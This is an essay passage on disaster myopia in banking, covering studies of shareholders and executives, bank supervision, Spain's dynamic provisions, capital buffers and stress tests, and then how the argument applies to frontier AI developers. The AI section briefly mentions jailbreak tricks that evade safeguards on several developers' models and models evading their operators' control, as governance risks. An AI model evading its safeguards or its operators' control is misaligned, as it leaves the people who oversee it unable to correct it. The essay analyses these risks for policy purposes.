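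The study also doesn't show why the managers were unworried. Cheng and colleagues note that bad incentives can distort beliefs. Someone whose bonus depends on selling mortgages has a reason to avoid thinking about how they might fail, and after a few years may sincerely see no problem. The house purchases show which managers expected a crash, but not whether the others were unworried because of disaster myopia or because their pay encouraged self-deception.

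### What bank shareholders expected

Shareholders have more reason than depositors to worry about a crisis, because they often lose far more. Although 39 percent of American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, depositors lost only 2.7 percent of average deposits. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, therefore used bank share prices to infer whether investors saw the danger in a boom.

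Suppose a bank's shares will be worth 110 in a year if there is no crisis and 30 if there is one, and the chance of a crisis is 10 percent. On average the shares will be worth 102. Investors who know this and want a return of 5 percent will pay about 97. If they ignore the risk of a crisis, they will pay nearly 105 and lose 2.6 percent on average. Investors who see that a crisis has become more likely should therefore pay less for the shares, and their average return should not fall.

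Baron and Xiong collected data on 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They measured a credit expansion by how much bank lending had grown relative to the economy over the previous three years. Larger expansions were followed by more frequent crashes in bank shares and by lower average returns on them. An expansion one standard deviation larger went with returns 11.4 percentage points lower over the next three years.

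After the largest expansions, those above the 95th percentile, bank shares returned 37.3 percent less over three years than safe assets. A greater appetite for risk might explain why investors accepted a small reward for holding bank shares, but it can't easily explain why they accepted an expected loss when they could have sold and held something safe.

Limited liability doesn't explain the losses either. A bank's ability to gamble at its depositors' expense makes its shares more valuable, so informed investors will pay more for them, but not so much that they expect to lose money. Of all the evidence on the 2008 crisis and earlier ones, these losses most clearly distinguish misjudgment from moral hazard, at least for shareholders.

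Baron and Xiong's evidence also partly answers the objection that nobody can know the true chance of a shock. Nobody can know it for one bank in one year, but with data from 20 countries over most of a century, researchers can see how bank shares fared on average after many booms. Baron and Xiong defined each boom using only information available at the time, and their result holds between 1950 and 2003, a period that excludes both the Depression and the 2008 crisis.

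Booms tend to happen in several countries at once, so the dataset contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Baron and Xiong grouped the largest expansions into 19 historical episodes and still found losses that were unlikely to be due to chance. Nineteen is a good number of episodes for this subject, but a few unusually bad ones could strongly influence the average.

Investors at the time also lacked this 20-country dataset. A shareholder in the 1920s could have noticed that credit was growing quickly, but had no such record of what usually came next. Some of the losses may therefore reflect ignorance of the link between booms and crashes. In that case investors still systematically underestimated risk, but the availability heuristic isn't needed to explain why.

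Baron and Xiong have one result that fits disaster myopia better than general optimism. Credit expansions were followed by both low returns on bank shares and more crashes. High share prices relative to dividends, which many economists take as a sign of optimism, were followed by low returns on bank shares but not by more crashes. This difference suggests that investors in a credit boom neglect the worst outcomes in particular. Returns were lowest when rapid credit growth and high share prices occurred together.

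In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018) found a similar pattern among individual American banks. They sorted listed banks from 1973 to 2014 by how quickly their loans had grown over three years. Over the next three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter did significantly worse than shares in the slowest-growing quarter. The fast growers also became less profitable and had to set aside more for bad loans.

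Comparing banks in the same years helps because a recession that hits every bank can't explain the differences between them. The pattern suggests that investors did not see how bad the new loans were, but it is less clear whether the banks knew. A bank that sets aside too little for loan losses during a boom may have misjudged its loans, or it may be hiding losses, as in Rajan's theory.

Baron and Xiong's results also don't show whether bankers themselves missed the risk, because share prices would have behaved the same way if bankers had understood it and shareholders had not. The evidence on house purchases makes this less likely for the mortgage boom of the 2000s, since people in the industry seem to have been no more worried than people outside it. Each study makes up for a weakness in the other, but neither covers the executives who set a bank's policy.

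### Executives who kept their shares

If pay caused the crisis, banks whose chief executives had the worst incentives should have done worst. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on large American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011). Banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake alongside shareholders did no better in the crisis, and by some measures did worse. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or more stock options did not do worse than others.

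The chief executives also kept their shares as the crisis approached and lost a great deal of money. They would presumably have sold if they had known that their banks were about to suffer huge losses. This is similar to the evidence on the managers' houses, but it concerns people with far more power over lending.

Their study tests whether executives acted against their shareholders, but not whether executives and shareholders together gained at the expense of depositors and taxpayers. Because of limited liability, a chief executive who owns many shares may take more risk. If so, we would expect the weak performance of banks whose chief executives' interests were well aligned with those of shareholders.

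Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann gave another reason for doubt in *The Wages of Failure* (2010). They studied the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. The executives lost heavily on the shares they still held, but they had taken out so much in bonuses and share sales since 2000 that they still made a large net gain over the whole period.

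An executive who loses heavily in a crash may still have gained overall by taking hidden risks. Suppose the risky policy pays the executive 10 a year for seven years, half in cash and half in shares that cannot be sold. A crash then makes the shares worthless, so the executive loses 35 and keeps 35. A careful policy would have paid 4 a year, or 28 in total. The executive is therefore 7 better off despite the crash, and the gain would have been larger if the crash had come later.

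The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem in the debate. Past payouts can explain why an executive would accept a small risk of disaster, but not why an executive who expected a disaster soon would keep shares they could sell. Selling might have alarmed investors or broken the bank's own rules, so keeping shares is imperfect evidence of confidence. I think it still counts against the view that executives foresaw the crash, but it leaves open whether pay made them careless about a risk they considered remote.

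### A direct test of disaster myopia

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, explicitly tried to test the disaster myopia hypothesis. They assembled data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009 and concluded that the crisis showed disaster myopia in the banking sector. The dataset is impressive, but the test provides much weaker evidence than that conclusion requires.

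They had no measure of what banks believed, so they inferred it from each bank's balance sheet. They divided the bank's liquid assets by its liabilities other than short-term funding, and treated a higher ratio as a sign that the bank was taking more risk. The ratio was meant to capture a mismatch between how quickly a bank's assets and debts fall due.

The ratio can fall even when a bank becomes more vulnerable to a run. Suppose a bank has 10 in government bonds and 20 of long-term debt, so that its ratio is 0.5. If it replaces half of that debt with overnight borrowing, the ratio rises to 1, and the bank has become more vulnerable. But if it instead sells all its bonds and lends out the money, it also becomes more vulnerable, yet the ratio falls to zero, which would suggest that it had stopped taking risks. Guttentag and Herring expected banks to shift from bonds to loans in this way during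 a long calm.

Cornand and Gimet found that a bank's ratio was strongly related to its ratio the year before, and that it tended to be higher when the economy was growing and share prices were steady. They also found that the ratio rose in the mid-2000s and fell after 2007, and they interpreted this pattern as evidence of myopia.

Banks change their balance sheets slowly whatever they believe, so the link from year to year is weak evidence of myopia. Banks that were gambling on a bailout or matching their rivals would also have produced a rise before the crisis and a fall after it. Missing data also reduced the samples, and the estimates for 2007 use about 3,000 banks or fewer.

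The period studied is also a problem, because a test of disaster myopia needs banks that differ in how long ago they had their last shock, and eight years with one worldwide crisis provide almost no such variation. Berger and Udell's comparison of banks at different points in their own cycles comes closer to testing the hypothesis, although it concerns milder losses and doesn't mention the hypothesis by name.

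### What lenders have said since

Researchers studying 2008 had to infer what lenders thought from what they did, but the Federal Reserve asks banks directly about their current lending. In its July 2026 survey, banks most often cited competition as their reason for easing standards.

Banks' answers about whether they have changed their standards seem to reflect their actual lending. *Real Consequences of Bank Mortgage Lending Standards* found that mortgage denial rates were about 1 percentage point higher when loan officers reported tightening. The reasons banks give for changing their standards are harder to check. Competition is a convenient explanation to give a regulator because it shifts responsibility to others.

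If the answers are accurate, banks know they are loosening their standards and would rather not. Charles Prince took the same view of Citigroup's loans to private equity firms. The answers support Guttentag and Herring's argument about competition, but they do not show whether the rivals are myopic, have cheaper funds or are willing to take more risk.

Some of these rivals are private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Like the newcomers in the subprime market, they compete for borrowers whom established lenders already serve. But their money does not come from insured depositors, so less of any loss falls on the public, at least directly. If such a fund underprices the risk of a shock, deposit insurance can't be the main reason. Its investors may have misjudged the risk, or its managers may be earning fees on loans whose losses will fall on the investors. Researchers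 could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the managers keep their own money in the fund, much as Fahlenbrach and Stulz checked whether bank executives kept their shares.

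## Rules meant to hold during a boom

If banks loosen their standards because each would lose too much by tightening alone, a rule that binds them all could help. Charles Prince asked officials for an order of this kind in 2007. But someone has to write and enforce such a rule, which means deciding that banks are taking too much risk while their profits are high and their losses low. Guttentag and Herring argued that bank supervisors, the officials who monitor individual banks, face much the same difficulty as the banks.

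### What supervisors cannot show

Supervisors have traditionally examined a bank's current condition. Even American supervisors' computerized "early warning systems" looked for trouble that had already begun. A bank with few bad loans looks healthy by this method even if it could not survive a shock.

If a supervisor still objects to the bank's exposure, the managers can ask how likely the shock is, and nobody knows. Suppose the supervisor puts the simplified bank's yearly chance of a shock at 2 percent and the managers put it at 0.2 percent. Thirty years without a shock have about a 55 percent chance if the supervisor is right and a 94 percent chance if the managers are. The record therefore slightly favors the managers, and the supervisor has no other evidence that would settle the argument.

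There is more than one defensible way to measure a bank's exposure to a country. In December 1982, the nine large American banks had claims on Britain equal to 55.2 percent of their capital, or 87.7 percent including contingent claims, such as credit promised but not yet paid out. Even after supervisors had chosen a definition, they doubted that they had the competence or legal authority to set a limit.

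Supervisors also tend to share the optimism of a boom, and those who don't may lack the influence to act. Herring observed that supervisors in most countries have great difficulty restraining a very profitable bank, even when they believe it is increasingly vulnerable. After a crisis their influence soars, and they press banks to rebuild their defenses when the losses have already happened.

Guttentag and Herring thought American supervisors could not require much more capital than foreign supervisors did without crippling American banks' ability to compete. A strict country is then in roughly the same position as a careful lender among less careful ones. In the Group of 30's 1982 survey, most of the American banks already complained of burdensome rules, which they said officials could relax without weakening their control.

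Guttentag and Herring considered supervisors better placed than banks to resist disaster myopia, if they organized their work around that goal. They wanted explicit procedures for identifying shocks with a non-trivial probability, and limits on banks' exposure to each one, similar to the existing limits on loans to a single borrower.

### Measure and confront

American supervisors settled for a milder approach. They adopted a single definition of exposure to a foreign country and used it to check that each bank knew how its exposure compared with other banks', had a proper system for deciding how much to lend, and told its directors when an exposure passed a certain level. They did not tell banks to lend less. Guttentag and Herring called this approach "measure and confront".

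Reporting a bank's exposures to its directors should help when the problem is inattention. Prince might have learned earlier of Citigroup's $43 billion of super-senior tranches and related commitments if supervisors had thought to count them. But he doubted that he would have reacted. A director who learns that an exposure equals half the bank's capital, but considers the danger negligible, has no reason to reduce it. Comparisons with other banks may even reassure the director. Herring warned that when supervisors judge a bank against its peers, they assume the peers are prudent and encourage herding.

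Supervisors also adopted the approach late, applying it to foreign lending only after exposures had become very high. Between 1978 and 1981, rising interest rates brought America's savings and loan associations, which specialized in mortgages, to the brink of insolvency. Their federal supervisor did not begin to develop a similar approach to interest-rate risk until 1984.

Supervisors relied more on requiring extra capital, which can absorb losses from any shock. Banks found ways to comply without becoming safer. In 1985, for example, many American banks sold their headquarters. Selling a building recorded at 1 for 3 raises a bank's recorded capital by 2, although the bank is no richer. A bank that does raise capital can also take on more exposure, which may leave it as close to insolvency as before. Regulators could tie the requirement to particular exposures, but Guttentag and Herring expected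 them to recognize an exposure as dangerous only after a shock. The extra requirements for lending to foreign countries came after the debt crisis and applied mostly to countries already in trouble.

### Spain's dynamic provisions

In 2000 the Bank of Spain introduced a rule that became stricter automatically in good years. A provision is an amount that a bank subtracts from its profit to cover losses on loans. Banks normally made provisions when particular loans showed signs of trouble, so they set aside least when times were best. The Spanish rule required them to provide for average losses over a whole economic cycle. In simplified form:

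addition to the reserve = average loss rate × loans − this year's provisions for particular bad loans

Suppose a bank has 100 of loans and the average loss rate is 1 percent. In a good year it sets aside 0.5 for particular bad loans and adds another 0.5 to the reserve. After six such years the reserve holds 3. If a recession then brings losses of 2.5 in a year, the formula gives −1.5, so the bank takes 1.5 from the reserve and deducts only 1 from its profit, as in every other year. Two such years would empty the reserve. The actual rule also set a ceiling and a floor for the reserve.

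Under this rule a bank sets aside more when it sees fewer losses, the opposite of what a lender using the availability heuristic would do. The rule also corrects the misleading profits that attract new lenders in a boom. If the simplified bank had to set aside 0.6 a year for the shock, it would report its long-run return of 5 percent every year, instead of 12.5 percent in calm years.

However, at 0.6 a year, the bank would need 37 years to build a reserve that, together with its capital of 8, could absorb a loss of 30. The calm would have less than an even chance of lasting that long. Spain's rule also did not provide for a shock of this kind. Its estimate of average losses came from the most recent cycle, which, as Herring pointed out, is a single observation with a very large margin of error.

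In *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers, and credit supply*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) studied the rule using Spanish records of business loans. How much the rule affected a bank depended on the kinds of loans it made. If two banks lend to the same firm and the more affected bank cuts its lending more, the firm's need for credit can't explain the difference.

During the boom, banks that had to set aside more for loan losses lent less than other banks to the same firms, but the effect on the firms was small and brief. An earlier draft, *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012), reports that firms' total credit showed no discernible fall after three quarters and that their size, employment and survival did not change. The firms apparently borrowed instead from less affected banks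 or from other lenders. The rule therefore did little to restrain the boom itself.

In the bust, the reserves mattered much more because firms could no longer switch lenders easily. In the published estimates, an extra percentage point of capital buffer going into the crisis raised credit to firms by 9 percentage points, their employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. The employment effect was 2.7 points in the draft, so its size is less certain than its direction.

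Herring called the provisions a partial answer to disaster myopia. He admired the automatic rule because supervisors did not have to bargain with profitable banks. He thought it had probably reduced the damage, although nobody could have expected it to provide for losses as large as those that came. He found it highly implausible that the reserves had made investors complacent, as some observers had suggested. He worried more that investors might take fright when a bank runs down its reserve in a crisis, just as losses are rising.

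### The countercyclical capital buffer

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced a related tool, the countercyclical capital buffer, in 2010. Authorities require banks to hold extra capital when credit has grown too fast and remove the requirement in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

The committee's guide uses the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between the ratio of private credit to GDP and its long-run trend. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, give the formula. The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points. Between 2 and 10 points it is

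buffer rate = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

percent of risk-weighted assets, and above 10 points it stays at 2.5 percent. If credit is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 144 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 percent.

The guide does not require anyone to estimate the chance of a crisis. But it calculates the trend from past data, so a long enough boom raises the trend and makes the same amount of credit look less excessive. After a bust, a trend still raised by the boom can hide a new expansion.

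Döme and Sigmund calculated that if European authorities had followed the guide before 2008, banks would have needed about €289 billion of additional capital by 2006. EU governments later spent roughly €240 billion supporting financial institutions. The comparison is encouraging but rough, because spare capital at a Polish bank would not have rescued an Irish one, and banks that already held more than the minimum might have met part of the new requirement without raising more. The Bank of England has estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting credit, which is more than the guide's maximum of 2.5 percent.

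The formula is not binding. The Basel Committee calls its approach "guided discretion". Depending on the country, the decision belongs to the central bank or supervisor, a political authority such as the finance ministry, or a committee. Döme and Sigmund found that neither the formula nor the additional indicators recommended by the EU's risk board explained European decisions from 2014 to 2023.

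Authorities seldom built up much of a buffer before trouble came. European buffer rates stayed low between 2015 and 2019. When the pandemic began in March 2020, every authority that had a buffer cut or removed it, but they had little to release. The Federal Reserve kept the US buffer at zero throughout the expansion that ended in 2020. The American Banker opinion article *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work* proposes abolishing the buffer and praises stress tests.

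This record is not quite a failure to act on a warning, because many countries had a negative credit gap in those years and other indicators showed no excessive credit growth. With a negative gap, the formula would also have set the buffer at zero. Although the pandemic was not a credit shock, it showed that a buffer is of little use if authorities wait for a boom before building it.

Many supervisors no longer wait for risks to rise before requiring a countercyclical capital buffer. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had adopted, or were adopting, a buffer above zero for times when risks are neither low nor high. The target is 2 percent in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and 1 percent in most of the others. One reason the jurisdictions gave was that they might not recognize a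 growing risk in time. A standing buffer lets supervisors ask banks to hold more capital without first proving that the banks are overexposed.

### Stress tests with a fixed scenario

In a supervisory stress test, officials choose the scenario, such as a severe recession, and its probability does not enter the calculation. If officials assume that a class of borrowers defaults and the simplified bank loses 30, its managers cannot reduce the loss by arguing that the default has only a 0.2 percent chance of happening. They also can't choose a mild scenario, as the bankers at Haldane's seminar did. Because all the large banks face the same test, none loses business to a domestic rival by preparing for it.

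The stress test corrects disaster myopia only if officials choose a severe enough scenario and calculate the losses realistically. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), the economist David Aikman argued that they no longer calculate the losses realistically. Scenarios have become harsher, but the results have become predictable and reassuring.

His main example is the Bank of England's 2021 test, which assumed a fall in global growth about seven standard deviations below the average, roughly as bad as the collapse of 2020. The banks' main capital ratio fell by five to six percentage points, and no major bank missed its minimum. In 2020, markets stabilized only after massive intervention by central banks. A measure based on share prices suggested at the time that British banks would be £50 billion to £60 billion short of capital in a severe fall in markets.

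Aikman's explanation is partly technical. The stress tests assume that funding markets keep working, that no large foreign bank fails chaotically, and that banks know from the start when the recession will end. They also rely on banks' own models, which use data mostly from fairly calm periods or from crises in which governments stepped in. The estimated losses can therefore be too low even when the scenario is severe.

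Aikman also blames incentives. The authorities that run stress tests usually supervise the banks too, so a bad result would reflect badly on their own work. In 2016 the Bank of England's test found weaknesses at three banks. In 2017 it found none that required action, and the later announcements he quotes were just as reassuring. By contrast, in a 2020 IMF test, about 30 percent of the world's most important banks fell below a capital ratio of 8 percent.

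Aikman acknowledges that the results would also be reassuring if banks really had become much safer. The IMF's test used a different scenario and different banks, and measures based on share prices have their own faults. His strongest evidence is probably that the assumptions leave out what made past crises severe. He recommends reverse stress tests, which can't end with every bank passing because they start from the failure of the banking system and work backwards to what could cause it.

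### Which rules tighten while times are good

Spain's formula made banks add to their reserves in good years without an official having to announce that the boom was dangerous. Authorities with discretion over the countercyclical buffer mostly left it low, but the Basel formula would also have left it low in many countries. The trigger matters at least as much as whether the rule is automatic. Spain's reserves grew when losses were low, as they are in almost any calm period. The Basel gap opens only when credit grows unusually fast, so the formula would not raise the buffer in a calm period when banks become vulnerable in some other way, such as by giving up covenants.

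A standing buffer doesn't require officials to choose a trigger, but it doesn't grow as the danger grows. Stress tests can raise capital requirements as a boom continues, because officials can make the scenario harsher. The Bank of England sets the severity of its scenarios according to how vulnerable the financial system appears. But if Aikman is right that even extreme scenarios produce modest losses, a harsher scenario will not lead to much more capital.

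Officials can also weaken or end automatic rules. In 2005, while the Spanish economy was growing strongly, the Bank of Spain revised its provisioning rules. It raised the amount that banks had to set aside but lowered the ceiling on the reserve, which modestly loosened the requirements for most banks overall. Efforts to harmonize accounting and regulation across countries later ended the system. Herring noted that Spain could try the system only because its central bank had the power to set accounting rules for banks.

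### Whether the rules wear away in calm years

American and British officials have eased, or proposed to ease, parts of their rules since 2025. Their stated reasons are some evidence of whether they think the danger has passed.

In the United States, a large bank's stress test determines an extra capital requirement called the stress capital buffer. Banking associations sued the Federal Reserve in 2024, arguing that the tests were too opaque. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also criticized the tests for limited transparency, unreasonable changes from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Fed then proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment.

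Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposals, warning in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) of an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". He expected the projections to become too optimistic, partly because banks could game the test. For example, a bank that knows the Fed's model underestimates losses on one type of loan can make more of those loans. It will then look safer in the test while becoming more exposed to losses the model misses.

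In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze requirements at outdated levels. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported in June that the banks' combined capital fell less in the test than in any year since a reform in 2020. New buffers based on that result would probably have been lower on average, so the freeze may not have helped the banks.

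The Fed adopted the final stress test rules on September 30 by six votes to one. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, explains that the Fed will seek comments every year and average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's projected loss rises from 3 to 5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, its averaged result will at first rise only to 4 percent. Requirements will therefore respond more slowly to both new dangers and improvements. 鲍 (Bao), in the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that averaging begins in 2028, and that the Fed expects it to halve the yearly swings without materially changing the overall level of capital. After passing the 2026 test, the large banks paid out record amounts to shareholders.

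The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) lowered Britain's benchmark for banks' Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity, from about 14 to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *UK FPC assessment of bank capital requirements* (2025), lists better measurement of risk and the reduced systemic importance of some banks among the reasons. The Bank also argued that a resilient banking system should support growth, and cited the latest stress test as evidence of resilience. If the tests are as biased as Aikman believes, the case for lower capital rests partly on biased evidence.

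In November 2026 the Bank of England proposed cutting capital requirements for major banks by about half a percentage point. According to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), regulators will consider lower minimums on domestic lending to offset the standing 2 percent buffer. Lower minimums would cancel part of the protection the buffer adds in normal times, although capital that officials can release in a crisis may be more useful than capital banks must always hold. The Bank estimates that its wider reforms could free £175 billion for lending, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

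The officials do not seem to have forgotten that crises happen. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day as the proposal, describes a heightened risk that several vulnerabilities will cause trouble at once, and the Bank warned that cutting capital much further would endanger stability and growth. In the United States, banks openly pressed for looser rules, and the Fed defended its changes as fairer and more predictable. This evidence fits lobbying or a greater tolerance for risk better than disaster myopia. The claim that banks now measure risk better is harder to classify, because officials would sincerely make it whether the danger had shrunk or they had stopped seeing it.

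Some rules have become stricter during the same calm period. The ECB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build up resilience* reports that a growing number of European authorities have begun setting the buffer early in the cycle since 2017. Poland planned to reach its 2 percent target in September 2026, and Spain its 1 percent target in October 2026. Many of these authorities acted after learning from the pandemic how useful it is to have a buffer they can release. That lesson is sensible, but the availability heuristic would also make authorities more cautious soon after a shock. The harder test will be whether they keep the buffers once the pandemic is a distant memory.

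## Whether the argument applies to AI developers

Some researchers want AI developers to face rules like those that banks have faced since 2008. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that oversight of frontier AI has two gaps that bank regulation had before the crisis. Discovering a risk doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, and checking each model separately can miss a danger that builds up across the industry, such as a trick that evades the safeguards on several developers' models. Mehta proposes safety requirements that tighten when capabilities grow unusually fast, much as the Basel buffer rises with credit.

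Mehta's comparison is mainly about regulators. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) looks at the firms, and finds that conditions which preceded past disasters, including short-term financial thinking and a culture of "no bad news", are widespread in the technology industry. It describes the 2008 crisis as a case in which new financial technology gave people a reason and a means to under-rate and hide risk, though only the under-rating could be disaster myopia.

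Other comparisons with 2008 are about money or jobs. The column *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now* recalls how unprepared officials were when the housing bubble burst. *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) argues that the labor market deserves more attention than the financial system.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) contains the closest match to Guttentag and Herring's argument. Trout's explanations for why developers might take too little care to prevent catastrophes include a race for market share, availability bias, overconfidence and the winner's curse. Trout draws on research by Howard Kunreuther and Paul Slovic, whose work on household insurance Guttentag and Herring also used. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, but the company did not fund Trout's research.

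### Whether the feared loss is rare

Several prominent people in AI have put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more, which is too high to call rare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said 20 percent. According to Trout, Bengio's colleague Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent.

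These figures are hard to compare with a bank's yearly risk because they cover different outcomes and most have no time frame. Spread evenly over thirty years, Hinton's estimate is between 0.35 and 0.74 percent a year, well below the simplified bank's 2 percent. If the whole risk fell within five years, the yearly risk would be 2.1 to 4.4 percent.

The simplified bank's shock also recurs, so someone with a long enough record could estimate how often it comes. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction that way. Smaller catastrophes, such as an AI agent disabling critical infrastructure, resemble Guttentag and Herring's shock more closely, because people would survive them and could later forget them.

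The other half of the premise, that nobody knows the probability of a disaster, applies to AI at least as well as to banking. Experts disagree widely, there is no record of AI catastrophes, and nobody understands the mechanism well enough to calculate the odds.

The threshold heuristic fits AI developers less well, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent has not rounded it down to zero. But people can state one probability and act on another, and they give up nothing by making a public estimate.

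### What a quiet run of releases shows

For an AI developer, the equivalent of a calm decade in banking is a series of model releases with no disaster afterward. That record is some evidence of safety, but each new model is more capable than the models the record covers.

An illustrative scenario in the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows that a calm period may be weak evidence of safety. Developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of a catastrophe on the way is 75 percent, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. The total hazard is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the first fifteen months account for about 0.35, and the chance of getting through them safely is about 71 percent (e^−0.35). After fifteen months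 without a catastrophe, a developer would still face a 65 percent chance of one in the next three. These numbers are assumptions, not forecasts, but whenever danger grows with capability, a calm period will understate the danger ahead, though less dramatically than in this scenario.

Small AI failures, such as chatbots inventing company policies, are frequent and public, which could keep the danger easy to imagine. But Trout points out that developers have a commercial reason to fix such faults, because customers dislike them. Ordinary faults could therefore become rarer while the danger of a catastrophe grows. Citibank's low losses on foreign loans in the 1970s gave similar false reassurance.

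But when a model evades its operators' control on a small scale, the incident is evidence about larger losses of control. Banks had no such regular warnings of a transfer shock. If the availability heuristic affects developers, frequent small failures should keep their estimates of the larger risk from falling.

### What caution costs a developer

A developer that makes its chatbot more reliable can expect to win customers. Trout argues that work on preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward and takes money and time from work that does. A bank that charges borrowers for the risk of a shock its rivals ignore is in a similar position.

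Funding adds to the pressure. When Trout wrote, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which made sense only if they expected very rapid growth. A startup that slowed down might lose its investors' support. Its staff could also leave for a rival, since California law voids contracts that would prevent them from doing so. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Either competition or a sincere belief that the tests would find nothing could explain this.

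The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives more direct support for the effect of competition. In each round, participants chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Their choices depended on what the opponent did and on fear of falling behind, and appetite for risk alone did not explain them. The game is too simple to show how strong the effect is inside a company.

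A careful bank can shrink, wait for the shock and lend again afterwards, but a careful developer may not have this option. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys the business of all of them. Even a much smaller disaster could hurt the whole industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years, whoever owned them. Caution therefore protects a developer less than it protects a bank, which gives the developer less reason to be careful but more reason to want its rivals restrained.

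American nuclear operators acted on that reason after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up a body to inspect one another's plants, which Trout considers unusually effective. Frontier developers should find it easier than banks would to set up such a body, because there are far fewer of them. Trout thinks their existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, still needs to improve a great deal.

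Having few firms also limits a version of the winner's curse. If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 14 percent with three developers and 40 percent with ten. One such mistake could harm everyone, whereas a lender's mistake mostly harms the lender and its creditors.

### Who bears the loss

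Trout asked which developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many startups would have gone bankrupt, and it was unclear whether OpenAI could pay. Trout was somewhat surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem.

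The argument may apply to larger losses. A developer with $50 billion of assets that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. The owners of the simplified bank bear a larger share of their loss, 8 out of 30. Insurers would cover little of the rest of the damage, because existing policies almost certainly exclude events such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Governments might also rescue a developer they considered vital to the economy or national security, which would further weaken its incentive to avoid such losses.

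Limited liability doesn't protect anyone from extinction. A chief executive who expects to die in the disaster has a strong selfish reason to avoid it, unlike a banker who expects to keep past bonuses if the bank fails. But someone who weighs only their own life against a chance of enormous wealth and influence may accept far more risk than the rest of the world would.

### A short calm with no disaster before it

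In Herring's account, lenders gradually forget a disaster, but there has been no AI catastrophe for developers to forget. If developers judged the risk of catastrophe only by how easily examples came to mind, their estimates should have been low from the start, but some were strikingly high.

One possible explanation is that people based these estimates on arguments rather than experience. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, students who read the odds gave rare outcomes more weight than students who learned them by sampling. People who first learned about the danger of AI from books may likewise worry less as they gain experience with models that cause no catastrophe. This is speculation, but the effect would resemble disaster myopia, even though no disaster had occurred.

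The calm in AI has also been short, about four years if the commercial race began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Over four years without a disaster, the manager with the Gamma(1, 50) prior would lower an estimate of 2 percent only to 1.85 percent. But people facing a new technology have good reason to be less sure of their first estimates. With a Gamma(0.1, 5) prior, which has the same average, the same four years justify a fall to 1.1 percent. A rapid fall in the estimated risk is therefore weaker evidence of bias in AI than in banking, provided the danger has stayed constant.

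The most visible difference between AI developers and the bankers of the 1970s is that the developers talk more openly about disaster. Citibank's Jack Guenther denied in 1981 that a debt crisis was looming. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) quotes both. By September, Amodei was publicly advocating slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had voiced support.

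The developers sound much like Charles Prince asking officials to restrain all the banks at once. Their warnings, like his account, may be convenient for them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York legislator on technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Some critics suspect that regulation would mainly protect the leading companies from new rivals.

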